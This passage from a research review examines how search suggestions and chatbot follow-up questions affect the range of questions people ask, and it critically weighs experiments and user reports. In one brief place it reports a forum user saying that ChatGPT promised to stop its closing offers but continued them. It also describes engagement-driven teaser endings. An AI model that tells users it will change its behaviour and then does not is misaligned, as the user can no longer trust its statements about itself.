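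Neither figure shows that people got their search terms from the screen. The laboratory task asked for documents similar to one they had just read, so they were likely to reuse its vocabulary, and some would have thought of the terms anyway. The log figure may also include terms that people had already used themselves. If someone searches for "inequality", gets a list of titles containing that word, and keeps it in her next query, the method as described would count it as a term the system had displayed earlier, even though she typed it first. But the analysis left out several parts of the screen, such as related documents, so it missed some terms that people could have seen.

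Someone who measured only the *uptake* of suggestions, meaning the share that people accept or the share of next steps that come from them, would have concluded that Sowiport had little influence on what people typed. Most of its possible influence came from the documents on the screen. A study of assistants that measured only uptake could miss the same kind of influence, because an assistant's answer could also shape what people ask next, as it did for the researcher who noticed the word "clustering" in a chatbot's list of techniques and asked about it.

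### When people accept a suggestion

People rarely click on related searches. In one week of May 2010, when Microsoft's search engine Bing showed a list of suggestions alongside its results, users clicked on one of them about 4.6% of the time on average, and on any individual suggestion about 0.6% of the time. They used the lists more after rare queries and one-word queries. About 36% of the clicks on suggestions came directly after a click on a search result, so many people probably tried the results first.

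Experiments and observational studies have similar findings about who uses query suggestions and when. Niu and Kelly (2014) found that people with less search experience used more suggestions, and that people used more of them towards the end of a search and on harder topics. In *Adaptive Query Suggestion for Difficult Queries*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2012) found that suggestions help much more with difficult queries than with easy ones, and that suggestions for difficult queries should depend less on similarity to the original query.

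If people turn to suggestions mainly when they have run out of their own ideas, suggestions should displace fewer of their questions than the browser experiment implies, because they have fewer left to ask. But this is an inference from when people click, and someone who clicked late in a search might have thought of something herself a minute later. The inference may also not hold for suggestions that arrive earlier or are easier to accept.

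Where suggestions appear seems to matter a great deal. Vanderschantz and Hinze (2021) watched 50 New Zealand schoolchildren aged 9 to 13 use Google for school research. Forty-six used query suggestions, but only three used related searches. Children type slowly, so suggestions in the search box save them effort, while related searches require them to look elsewhere on the page. *Query Suggestions for Mobile Search*, by Kamvar and Baluja, similarly found that phone users rated entering queries as less demanding and more enjoyable when they had suggestions.

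Popularity by itself may matter less. *Effects of popularity and quality on the usage of query suggestions* (2010), by Kelly and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 23 people looked for documents on four topics. Each topic came with eight suggested queries, each labeled with the number of other people who had used it. Four of the numbers were high and four were low, but they did not influence which suggestions people chose. With only 23 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the result holds, common queries get more clicks because search engines put them first or because many people want the same thing, not because people prefer what others have chosen.

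### Narrower, broader and sideways

A suggestion can make a query more specific, make it more general, or move to a parallel topic. Boldi and colleagues classified how people changed their own queries in a 2008 Yahoo search log. The examples in the table start from the query "microsoft windows 7".

| Type of change | Example | Share of people's own changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel move | "microsoft windows 8" | 48–56% |
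| Specialisation | "microsoft windows 7 update" | 30–38% |
| Error correction | Fixing a misspelling | 5–10% |
| Generalisation | "microsoft windows" | 4–10% |

In 2010, by contrast, about 95% of Bing's suggestions were parallel moves of some kind, and very few were specialisations. Yet each suggestion was most likely to be clicked if it made the query more general or corrected an error, the changes people least often made themselves. Perhaps people use suggestions for moves that don't occur to them, or perhaps Bing was better at correcting spelling than at guessing a related interest. Parallel moves could still have received most of the clicks, because there were so many more of them. This analysis also classified suggestions by the words they shared with the query, which is only a rough guide to whether the topic changed.

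The way suggestions are organised can matter even when the suggestions themselves stay the same. SParQS, a prototype from 2012, sorted suggestions into labelled categories and placed alternatives side by side. Someone who typed "nikon" would see types of Nikon query beside the same types for "canon". In an experiment with 20 people and 20 topics, participants searched more successfully with SParQS than with an ordinary list of the same suggestions, and found the suggestions more helpful. This suggests that people make better use of suggestions when they can see how each one relates to their query. The experiment compared only layouts, so it can't show whether parallel moves widen a search more than specialisations do.

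Suggested queries may not be the best help for open-ended searches. In a 2007 experiment by White and colleagues, 36 people preferred suggested queries when looking for something specific, but when gathering background information they preferred links to the pages where earlier searchers had ended up.

### Leaving out the negative suggestions

A search engine can also affect what people look for by leaving suggestions out. The psychologist Robert Epstein has studied this at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018) reports that negative suggestions draw far more clicks than neutral ones. If a search engine removed the negative suggestions for one political candidate but kept them for the opponent, more people would presumably read criticism of the opponent. Epstein and others published a fuller version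 of the research in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2024. Epstein told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, that search companies could have "the power to shift a large number of votes without people's awareness".

*Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* (Epstein, 2017) argues that a longer list makes people more likely to click on some suggestion but weakens the pull of a negative one, and that four suggestions give a search engine the most control. The softmax reproduces both tendencies. Suppose a person's own query has V = 3, one negative suggestion also has V = 3, and every other suggestion has V = 1. As the list grows from one suggestion to four and then eight, the probability that she clicks on any of them rises from 50% to 58% and then 66%, while the probability that she clicks on the negative one falls from 50% to 42% and then 34%.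 The formula doesn't single out four, so the best number for control must depend on how attractive the options are and how the company weighs getting more clicks on suggestions against preserving the pull of negative ones.

Search engines do filter what they suggest. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (Liu, Pinoli and colleagues, 2024) found that the two companies suppress or modify completions in different ways, and that negative suggestions remain for every social group it examined. However, the study concerns stereotypes, not election candidates.

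A missing suggestion changes a vote only if the person relies on suggestions, follows one to different results, changes her mind because of them, and keeps her new opinion until the election. She will also see material from other sources in the meantime. An experiment that controls what people see can show that each step is possible, but not how often all of them happen outside the laboratory. Epstein is also a prominent critic of Google, which is a reason to want replications by other groups.

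The claim that people would be unaware of the effect is plausible even though many distrust autocompletion. Information Matters' *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) describes participants who saw completions as the output of an opaque system and often wanted tools to block or mute some of them. But people can only block suggestions they have seen, and even someone wary of suggestions has no way to notice that a particular one is missing.

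### The searches people write themselves

People's own searches can be narrow even without suggestions. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this, with 9,906 participants. It defines a narrow query as one that leans towards a particular answer, such as "caffeine health risks".

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime rates, then wrote a query to learn more about an assigned topic. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated the slant of each query. The queries tended to lean towards what people already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24 depending on the topic. In another study, 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they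 had been looking for confirmation.

Leung and Urminsky found independent support for one step in Epstein's argument, that changing a query can change an opinion, at least for a short time. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. To rule out an effect of the phrase itself, they gave 251 other people different queries about caffeine but identical, balanced results, and found no difference in beliefs.

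These findings show only a modest "narrow search effect". Depending on the topic, only 9% to 34% of the queries in the first study were slanted. In a study of 751 people, the beliefs of those who wrote their own caffeine query closely tracked their earlier ones, with a regression slope of 0.64. Only 0.045 of that slope, or about 7%, was attributable to the slant of their queries. When everyone searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks" instead, the slope was still 0.55. Most of the persistence in people's beliefs therefore came from something other than how they worded the search.

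Slant is also different from breadth. Someone who searches for the risks of caffeine for sleep, pregnancy and blood pressure makes three slanted queries but covers three aspects of the subject. Most of the studies allowed a single query, so they can't show how many aspects people would have covered in a longer search. Only one study, with 130 participants, prompted people to search again, and the second search did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs.

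An evaluation of suggestions should therefore compare them with what people actually search for unaided, rather than with an ideal search that covers every side. The Yahoo log supports this, since people rarely made their own queries more general. If a suggestion replaces a slanted query with a balanced one, or prompts someone to search more broadly, the person may be better off. Whether suggestions do this depends on how the system chooses them, and a system that learns from past clicks will pass on whatever slant earlier searchers had.

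### From a list of sources to a single answer

An assistant's suggestions could influence people more than a search engine's do. Autocompletion continues something people have begun to type, so they have usually had an idea of their own before they see any suggestions. An assistant can suggest questions they haven't begun to type, and they can click through one after another without putting any of their own into words.

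Search suggestions also differ from assistants' proposals in what the user sees after clicking. A search suggestion usually leads to a page of links to different sources, whose titles may contradict each other or raise points the user hadn't considered, while an assistant's proposal leads to a single written answer. "People also ask" falls between the two because it opens one short answer but leaves the other results on the page.

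The evidence that a slanted question does more harm in a chatbot than in a search engine is weak. Leung and Urminsky repeated their experiment with 774 people who read answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, a 2022 model) instead of Google results. Opposite queries moved beliefs about gas prices apart by 0.53 standard deviations with ChatGPT and 0.54 with Google. For crime rates the difference was larger with ChatGPT (0.53 against 0.29), and for nuclear energy it was much smaller (0.50 against 1.39). The comparison is rough, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to Google or ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have done no worse overall partly because its answers also mentioned the opposing view.

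A chatbot's answer can be broader than the question. In a later experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half received an answer written to be as relevant as possible, and half received one written to cover several perspectives, both limited to about 250 words. The broader answers left people with more positive beliefs about ageing and mental ability, and people rated them just as useful and relevant. The experiment didn't test whether those beliefs were more accurate, or whether people went on to ask a wider range of questions. But it shows that the effect of accepting a suggestion depends partly on the answer it leads to, which a designer can broaden without changing the suggestion.

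## Suggested follow-up questions in chatbots

Chatbot logs record which questions people clicked and which they typed. Researchers can use these logs to test whether clicking replaces typing by showing suggestions to only some people. A few have run such experiments, so the evidence in this section mostly concerns assistants' suggestions rather than icons or search suggestions.

### A news chatbot with and without suggestions

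Laban, Canny and Hearst (2021), in *What's The Latest?*, describe a chatbot that groups articles from 20 news sources into stories and gives each story its own chatroom. Readers see short messages about recent events and can type a question or click one of three suggestions. To prepare the suggestions, one language model writes questions that the articles could answer, and another identifies the paragraphs that answer each question. The chatbot tracks what a reader has already learned and suggests questions that are still unanswered, starting with those that the most unread paragraphs address.

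The researchers paid 56 crowd workers to read the news for eight minutes and asked them to choose at least two stories from a list of 20. They randomly assigned each worker to see these ranked suggestions, random questions that the ranking would have passed over, or no suggestions.

| Average per person | Ranked suggestions (18 people) | Random suggestions (16 people) | No suggestions (22 people) |
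|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested questions clicked | 11.9 | 8.2 | – |
| Own questions typed | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Stories opened | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Messages per story | 24.9 | 15.3 | 8.1 |

People shown ranked suggestions typed about a third fewer questions of their own than people shown none, and people shown random suggestions typed half as many. These differences were not statistically significant, so Laban and colleagues concluded that suggestions did not prevent people from asking their own questions. But a study with so few participants could easily have missed a real drop.

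The paper does not report how much the number of typed questions varied from person to person. A standard deviation of 2 questions is a reasonable guess, because with much less variation the drop from 2.2 to 1.1 would probably have been statistically significant. On that assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of ranked suggestions would run from about 2 fewer typed questions per person, which is nearly all the questions people would have typed, to 0.6 more. If ranked suggestions really reduced typed questions by 0.7 per person, an experiment of this size would detect the reduction only about one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 130 people in each group.

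Some of the missing questions probably weren't useful. Several people without suggestions typed "What can I ask?" or something similar, which is unnecessary with three examples on the screen. The experiment also favoured clicking more than a current assistant would. The chatbot had prepared its answers to the suggestions in advance, so typed questions took longer to answer, and 11 of the 34 people who left comments complained that it had not answered questions correctly. People with ranked suggestions also got through 13.4 questions in eight minutes, or one every 36 seconds, which left them little time to think of their own.

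People asked six times as many questions when they saw ranked suggestions, but they opened about three stories with or without suggestions. They may have asked about more subjects within each story, because the ranking skips questions that the reader's conversation has already answered. But the researchers did not count the subjects, and many questions can cover few subjects. Suppose someone reading about a plane crash clicks twelve questions, ten of them about casualties and one each about the cause and the airline. Her effective number of directions is about 1.8, which is lower than the 2 for someone who types only two questions, one about the cause and one about compensation.

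### A hint or a link

*Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (2024) reports an experiment in Japan that measured both the number of questions people asked and the variety of points they raised. The analysis covers 282 people, who each had to decide whether they supported three policies that might come before their city council, such as making doggy bags available at restaurants. They could question a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 before writing down their opinions. Everyone started with the same question, which asked for an overview of the policy, but the chatbot came in four versions:

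- The plain version only answered.
- The summary version added one line on a supporter's opinion and one on an opponent's.
- The hint version ended its first answer by mentioning a kind of person who would favour the policy and a kind who would oppose it, without giving their reasons.
- The link version gave the same hint with links to those people's opinions. Each click brought up more links, much as Google's "People also ask" box does.

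People asked 3.56 questions per task with the plain version, 3.54 with the summaries, 4.27 with the hint and 4.96 with the links. People with the links typed only 2.04 of their questions and clicked the rest. They typed about 40% fewer questions than people with the plain version and about half as many as people who saw only the hint.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that clickable suggestions displace typed questions, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The paper gives an average of 3.55 clicks, which added to the typed questions makes 5.59, not 4.96. It is also unclear from the paper whether the counts include the opening question, which the researchers filled in for everyone. If only the plain version's figure includes it, the drop shrinks from about 1.5 questions to 0.5.

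People who stop typing a question may still ask it by clicking a link. Some people who saw only the hint reported asking for the arguments on each side, which the links would have given them in one click. For them, a link would have saved typing without changing what they learned. One person who had the links said, "I didn't come up with new questions by myself", and relied on the links instead, so the links may not have displaced any of that person's own questions.

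To measure variety, the researchers compared each written opinion with a list of perspectives people commonly raise about that policy. Opinions covered 47.0% of the list with the hint and 42.1% with the plain version, a statistically significant difference. With the links, coverage was not significantly higher than with the plain version, despite the extra questions. The researchers conclude that a chatbot supports critical thinking better when it leaves room for questions than when it supplies them.

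The experiment gives good reason to think that a hint prompts people to type more questions than a link does, but much less reason to think that it broadens their opinions more. The paper reports coverage of 47.1% with the summaries, as high as with the hint, even though the summaries left less to ask about. It found no significant difference in coverage between the hint and the links. About 63% of people in each of those two groups said they had considered various perspectives, compared with 35% of those with the plain version. People also spent less time on each task with the links (574 seconds) than with only the hint (680 seconds).

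### Prompts in a side panel

In *PromptHelper*, Kim, Teleki and Caverlee (2026) try to make suggestions more varied with a panel beside a writing chatbot. The panel lists possible next prompts of different kinds, such as brainstorming, checking facts, reorganising a draft or asking for criticism. Many prompts contain alternatives in brackets to encourage people to edit them before sending. People open the panel themselves, so its prompts fall somewhere between suggestions the assistant volunteers and help a person has requested.

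Thirty-two people each completed four ten-minute writing tasks, two with the panel and two without. With the panel, they rated their ability to explore ideas about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale and their ability to express themselves about 0.5 points higher. The gain in expression was reliable only for academic writing. The panel made no reliable difference to mental effort or to whether people thought the result was worth the work.

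These ratings measure how exploring felt to participants. Kim and colleagues did not count the directions people took or compare the variety of what they wrote. The order of the tasks could also have exaggerated the difference, because for each type of writing, three quarters of the participants used the panel first and may have missed its help when they then rated the plain chatbot.

The participants' comments describe both possible effects of suggestions. One participant got a perspective for a story and wrote, "I wouldn't have discovered it on my own". Another was curious how closely the panel would match their own thinking, so they let it plan the whole conversation, and then reconsidered some opinions. Most participants said they edited the prompts or used them as inspiration, which suggests they were judging the prompts. But someone can judge every suggestion carefully and still never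 return to the idea they had before opening the panel.

### Questions the assistant asks

An assistant can also end its turn with a question. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions that merely keep a conversation going, such as "Would you like me to continue?", from "curiosity-oriented" questions, which draw attention to an assumption, an alternative or a gap in someone's knowledge. In four public collections of conversations, only 17% to 28% of the assistant's questions were curiosity-oriented.

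The researchers then showed 50 people messages users had written to chatbots, each with three possible replies: a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question. People most often preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but they more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them curious or keep them talking. They liked questions that invited them to reflect or explore better than questions about causes. They were also more open to questions when they wanted advice or creative help than when they wanted an explanation.

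The preference for direct answers is weak evidence of how people would react to a question that comes after a full answer. In the paper's example, a person worried about changing careers gets either advice or a question about what she hopes a new career would make possible, so choosing the question meant giving up the advice. The replies also always appeared in the same order, with the direct answer first.

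The conversation logs are harder to interpret. In three of the collections, people's next messages were about 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to show curiosity after the assistant asked a curiosity-oriented question than after it asked a comparable ordinary one. But a separate analysis of the next five messages found no reliable difference. The assistants may also have asked such questions because people were already curious. Borah and colleagues treat these results as associations. The results also concern questions the assistant asked people, which may affect them differently from suggested questions they could ask.

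### Next questions from outside the conversation

Most suggested questions follow from the last answer, but many of the questions people ask next do not. Shen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions*, examined 250 interactions with the assistant in Adobe's marketing software. They classified each person's next question by its relation to what came before:

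| Next question | Share |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to earlier questions in the session | 36% |
| Expands on a related topic | 30% |
| Follows up on the answer, for example with a next step | 11% |
| Other | 23% |

The researchers designed suggestions that expand on the topic or follow up on the answer. Even perfect suggestions of these kinds could match only about 41% of people's next questions. The unrelated questions presumably came from other things people had to do that day, which the assistant could not infer from its last answer.

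Suggestions tied to the last answer cannot supply these questions, but they can distract people from asking them. How much that matters probably depends on why the person had the question. If a marketer needs an answer to finish a campaign, the unfinished campaign will remind her to ask. The gardener who wondered about a virus has no such reminder unless the peppers turn yellow too. Displacement may therefore be less of a problem at work than when people search out of curiosity.

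Shen and colleagues also compared their suggestions with simpler ones that ignored earlier questions. Ten annotators familiar with the software judged the new suggestions more useful in 35% of comparisons and less useful in 28%. They judged them better for helping people discover features in 33% and worse in 23%. They rated the two sets equally good for diversity in 62%. The annotators were imagining themselves as users, so these judgments don't show what real users would click or what they would have asked instead.

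### What ChatGPT suggests now

In examples collected by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT completes prompts as people type and adds follow-ups to its answers, while Google's Gemini suggests prompts before a conversation begins. Smaller companies have adopted similar features. According to Gumloop's *How Do I Turn Off Suggested Follow-Up Questions in Agent Chat?* (2026), agents built with its software show up to three clickable questions after every response unless their owner turns them off. The company says these are meant to help guide the user's next question.

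OpenAI has changed the follow-up offers at the end of ChatGPT's responses more than once in 2026. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update…*, the company updated its model in March to reduce endings such as "I can tell you three things that…" after many users complained. In May it released GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as asking "fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". OpenAI, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), said this was to make responses less cluttered. On the same day, however, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would draw on past chats to offer more tailored ideas and next steps.

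Some users have had trouble getting rid of ChatGPT's suggestions. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* reports that the closing offers continued after a setting called "Show follow up suggestions in chats" was turned off. Users on OpenAI's forum report the same problem in *Disable or Customize the "Follow Up" Suggestions*, and one adds that ChatGPT said it would stop but didn't. This is probably because the setting controls clickable prompts in the interface, while the model writes its closing offers as part of the answer. If so, an evaluation can't assume that turning off this setting produces a chat without suggestions.

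OpenAI can influence the closing offers more directly through training and instructions. In a small test, Borah and colleagues gave a model 80 user messages that seemed to leave room for a follow-up question. The model asked a question in 7.5% of its replies when told to answer directly, and in 96% when told to ask if needed.

Since 9 October 2026, OpenAI has been testing "composer predictions" in Codex, its coding agent, with adults who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro. After Codex responds, a prediction of the user's next message may appear in the message box. The user can press Tab to accept it, then edit it before sending. Predictions are on by default, but users can turn them off in settings.

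Accepting a prediction takes one press of the Tab key, and the prediction may appear before the person has decided what to write. In a log that keeps only sent messages, an accepted prediction would look like a question the person thought of, so researchers would also need a record of each Tab press and any edits.

OpenAI's announcement does not give an acceptance rate. In the experiments, suggested questions made up 89% of the questions people asked the news chatbot when it showed ranked suggestions. With the Japanese chatbot's links, they made up between 64% and 72%, depending on which of the paper's totals is right. People probably use suggestions less in everyday life, because the experiments were short, paid tasks on subjects that participants chose from a list or were assigned.

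### Engagement and help

Many people suspect that companies add suggested follow-ups to the end of chatbot replies to keep users talking. Particle.news reports that users on Reddit and other forums called these endings engagement-driven, and that some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. A TechRadar writer compares leaving a conversation after a closing offer to ignoring a friend's message.

Suggestions can lengthen conversations. People who saw ranked suggestions exchanged three times as many messages per story with the news chatbot as people without suggestions, and they also found it more stimulating and satisfying. A longer conversation can be good for both the company and the user, so length alone can't show whose interests a suggestion serves.

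The case for suggestions is strongest when a person does not know what to ask. The people who asked the news chatbot what they could ask are one example. Shen and colleagues describe another, a new marketing employee who learns how the software calculates "profile richness" but still doesn't know what to do with the number. A suggested question about the consequences of exceeding the limit could show her why the number matters. This argument supports suggestions for beginners and on unfamiliar subjects, but it gives much less support to offering them after every answer, including when the job is done.

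OpenAI's cuts to follow-up questions are evidence against the idea that it simply wants as many messages as possible. The motive could still be commercial, since a company also has reason to remove a feature that drives customers away. Advertising could give OpenAI more reason to prolong conversations. ChatGPT shows advertisements to people on its Free and Go plans in several countries, and longer conversations could give it more chances to show them. Kim and colleagues see prompt suggestions themselves as an opportunity to bring commercial content into chats. The gardener might then click on a question about a brand of fertiliser without knowing that the manufacturer had paid for the suggestion.

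The purpose of a suggestion isn't clear from its wording either. The teasers that annoyed ChatGPT users held back information to make people ask for more. The Japanese chatbot did the same with a hint modelled on the cliffhangers of television series, and people typed more questions of their own. People may have reacted differently because of what each ending withheld and how often it appeared. They learned from the Japanese hint that others disagreed about the policy, and they saw it once per task. A promise of "three things" contains no information about the subject and loses its appeal if it follows every answer.

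A company's measure of success also affects which suggestions it keeps. Borah and colleagues warn against training models simply for longer conversations. Their experiment shows that a company would drop many of the curiosity-oriented questions if it kept the replies people preferred, but would add more of them if it kept the replies that made people want to continue. Neither measure would track whether people had stopped asking questions of their own.

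## Eight days of learning with ChatGPT or Google Search

The experiments with suggested questions took each person less than an hour. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) followed people for eight days while they learned about nutrition and meal planning, some with ChatGPT and some with Google Search. The experiment compared two whole ways of finding information, so it can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT's suggestions. But it shows how people used an assistant over several days, and a few participants described what happened when ChatGPT offered a next step.

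### A diary entry for every day

The researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned 40 to ChatGPT and 40 to Google Search. They chose moderate users of generative AI with some knowledge of and interest in nutrition. Google places AI-written summaries above many of its search results. To remove them, the Google group added "-ai" to every query, and the researchers checked screenshots to make sure.

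Each morning, both groups received the same prompt about a new subtopic, such as macronutrients (protein, fat and carbohydrates), meal timing or how to read a nutrition label. They spent at least ten minutes learning about it in any way they liked. Later that day, they spent at least twenty minutes writing a diary entry about how they had searched, what they had learned and what had been difficult. An entry written within hours depends less on memory than an interview weeks later, but it still contains only what the person noticed and thought worth writing down.

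To compare the entries, the researchers used a model that Ellis, Cox and Hall published in 1993, after studying how physical and social scientists look for information. It lists eight things people may do during a search:

- *Starting:* making a first query
- *Chaining:* following up on something already found, such as a link or a citation
- *Browsing:* looking around a subject without a specific question
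- *Differentiating:* using differences between sources to decide what to read
- *Monitoring:* returning regularly to particular sources
- *Extracting:* picking out the relevant information
- *Verifying:* checking that the information is correct
- *Ending:* finishing the search

Mittal and colleagues split several of these into finer categories and recorded which ones each entry described. They excluded the first day, when people were still getting used to the diary, leaving 98 entries from the ChatGPT group and 140 from the Google group.

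| What the entry described | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow query | 33% | 4% |
| Browsing without a specific question | 9% | 44% |
| Following up on one's own initiative | 37% | 28% |
| Following a path the technology suggested | 4% | 5% |
| Filtering by personal relevance | 44% | 49% |
| Filtering by credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Returning to particular sources | 0% | 19% |
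| Taking away facts or principles | 66% | 97% |
| Taking away a finished product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |
| Checking another source | 3% | 19% |
| Ending dissatisfied | 12% | 11% |

Some of these differences follow from the design of the two products. Google shows links to many organisations, so its users have to decide which ones to trust. ChatGPT gives one answer, so its users have little to choose between, and the 0% for credibility doesn't show that they had become careless. But they could have checked the answers elsewhere, and they described doing so in only three entries, two of them by the same person. In three other entries, people said they intended to check but didn't describe doing it.

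The figures for starting and browsing relate more to breadth. One ChatGPT user learning about macronutrients gave it their height, weight and activity level and asked how much of each to eat per day. A Google user searched for the amounts experts recommend for a balanced meal. On the second day, both groups were prompted to look up recommendations for their own goals, age or activity level, so personal questions fit the task. The ChatGPT group seems to have been more willing to ask them, presumably because a chatbot can tailor its answer to personal details.

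A search that starts narrow can still cover many topics. Someone who begins with her own diet, for example, may go on to ask about ten aspects of it. A person may also start with a broad query, read one page and stop. The researchers recorded how each search began but did not count the topics it covered, so we can't calculate an effective number of directions for either group from the diaries.

Mittal and colleagues warn readers not to treat the counts as measurements. The 98 entries came from only 14 people, who wrote seven each, so five people who always began with their own diet could account for all 32 narrow starts. The first author coded the entries, and the paper reports no check of how consistently a second coder would have agreed. The gap between 33% and 4% probably reflects a real difference between these two groups of people, but the gap in dissatisfaction, 12% against 11%, is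 too small to suggest one.

### Test scores and dropouts

After the eight days, participants took a knowledge test scored out of 17. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 points and the Google group 12.86. The paper reports a p-value of 0.069, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and describes this as a trend towards worse learning with ChatGPT. But that figure fits a one-sided test, which checks only whether the ChatGPT group did worse. A test for a difference in either direction gives about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 points in ChatGPT's favour to 2.9 points in Google's, so the true difference could be large or zero.

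The groups differed more clearly on two multiple-choice questions. One was about interpreting the nutrition label on a flavoured yogurt. The share of people who answered it correctly fell from 64% before the study to 57% afterwards in the ChatGPT group, and rose from 62% to 95% in the Google group. The other was about comparing animal and plant sources of protein, and 21% of the ChatGPT group answered it correctly, compared with 57% of the Google group. However, the researchers tested nine multiple-choice questions separately, and neither difference would be statistically significant after a standard correction for running nine tests.

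If the differences are real, the diaries contain possible reasons that have little to do with suggested next steps. ChatGPT users complained that they saw no pictures of real labels. One compared the advice with packets in the pantry, and another planned to look for examples on Google. On protein, one participant wrote that ChatGPT "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat". Such gaps in an answer can limit what a person learns, whether or not a suggestion follows.

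Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group finished the study, compared with 21 of the 40 in the Google group. Some left because they found it hard to write the entries, upload screenshots or keep going for eight days, and the researchers removed others whose entries stayed poor despite feedback. Random assignment should have made the original groups similar, but the people who remained in each may not have been. If ChatGPT frustrated people who like to explore, more of them may have left, and those who stayed would explore less than ChatGPT users in general. If mainly impatient people left, those who stayed would explore more.

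The researchers consider the higher dropout rate with ChatGPT consistent with the frustration in the diaries, though the difference was not statistically significant. They say they make no causal claim about how people's ways of searching affected their learning. Yet they conclude that "diminished agency" led to worse learning, which is more than the experiment can support.

### Four entries out of 98

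In just four entries, people in the ChatGPT group described following a path that ChatGPT had suggested, compared with 36 in which they described following up on their own initiative. Some of the four may not involve suggestions, because the category also includes returning to an earlier chat.

These results differ greatly from those of the short experiments with the news chatbot and the Japanese chatbot, in which people clicked on most of their questions instead of typing them. Those experiments recorded clicks on prominently displayed questions, whereas the diaries contain what people chose to mention about a product whose offers they could easily ignore.

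If the diaries are accurate, accepted proposals explain little of the narrowing in the ChatGPT group. Mittal and colleagues point to other features of the product. One is personalisation. When a participant asked a broad question about macronutrients, ChatGPT tailored its guide to them because it still had their details from the day before. Another is that users can continue an earlier chat. Someone reopened one and asked for a summary of the lessons so far, where a search engine would have required a new query. A third is that ChatGPT provides finished answers. Nearly half of the entries mention a meal plan, a grocery list or something similar. A person who has a meal plan may see no reason to learn the principles behind it and stop early, as the gardener may have done once she had a watering schedule.

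All of these features would remain if OpenAI removed every closing offer from ChatGPT. So it could easily be wrong to blame an assistant's suggestions when people explore less with it than with a search engine.

Four may also be too low. One participant asked how much of each macronutrient a balanced meal should contain. ChatGPT replied with a meal plan and offered a grocery list, which the participant accepted. The paper presents this as an example of ChatGPT's tendency to supply finished products, but doesn't state whether the entry also counted as following a suggestion. Finished products appear in 46 entries. If ChatGPT had offered the product in a quarter of them, suggestions would have played a part in about 12 entries instead of four.

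The diary template made accepted suggestions easy to miss. Participants were asked which queries they had tried, what they had learned and what had been unsatisfying, but not whether ChatGPT had proposed anything. Someone who replied "yes" when ChatGPT offered a grocery list may later remember having asked for one. Participants could report an unwelcome offer as unsatisfying, but had no obvious place to mention one they liked. The participant who accepted the grocery list also declined a sample meal plan, complaining that ChatGPT was "eager" to provide it during a conversation about something else.

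Another participant called the follow-up prompts "interruptive" because they steered the conversation towards diet when the questions were about science. Offers like these can distract a person even when she turns them down, and a count of accepted suggestions doesn't measure that distraction. The paper also doesn't report how many offers people saw, so the four acceptances could be out of ten offers or three hundred.

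The daily prompts limit what the study can show about displacement over time. Someone who drifted from macronutrients to grocery lists on the second day still received a prompt about meal timing on the third. People who learn on their own have no daily prompt to bring them back to the subject, so they may never return to a question they drop. Eight days is also short compared with the months that some browsing and chatbot logs cover.

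### One-sided questions in the laboratory

Liao had already worked on two experiments on how chat changes the questions people ask. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people to gather information for a short essay on a controversial topic, such as whether student debt should be forgiven. Each person used a web search page, a chatbot built on GPT-4 (a model from 2023), or a version of that chatbot that linked to its sources. All three drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic.

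The researchers measured how one-sided each person's questions were by subtracting the percentage that went against their existing opinion from the percentage that favoured it. The result was 1.5 percentage points with web search, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that showed its sources. People asked about three and a half questions each, so the difference between web search and either chatbot was roughly half a question per person.

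People's essays were equally one-sided with all three systems, and their opinions hardly changed. But when they read one article from each side afterwards, chatbot users preferred the article they already agreed with by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for web searchers.

Part of the difference in questions may reflect when people express a preference during a search. A full sentence to a chatbot can easily carry an opinion that a few keywords typed into a search engine often leave out. Web searchers also choose which results to open, and they favoured their own side, with an average of 4.48 clicks on agreeing articles and 3.28 on opposing ones. That is a lean of about 15%, calculated in the same way as for the questions and leaving out neutral articles. The chatbot users' questions leaned by about the same amount.

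In the second experiment, 148 more people used chatbots that Sharma and colleagues had deliberately biased. The one-sidedness of people's questions rose to 42.9% with a chatbot that shared their opinion. It was 12.3% with a chatbot that opposed their opinion, close to the 15.6% for the neutral chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two biased chatbots, and that comparison alone shows that the answers had a large effect on the questions that followed. The comparison with the neutral chatbots was not randomised, because the neutral group came from the first experiment.

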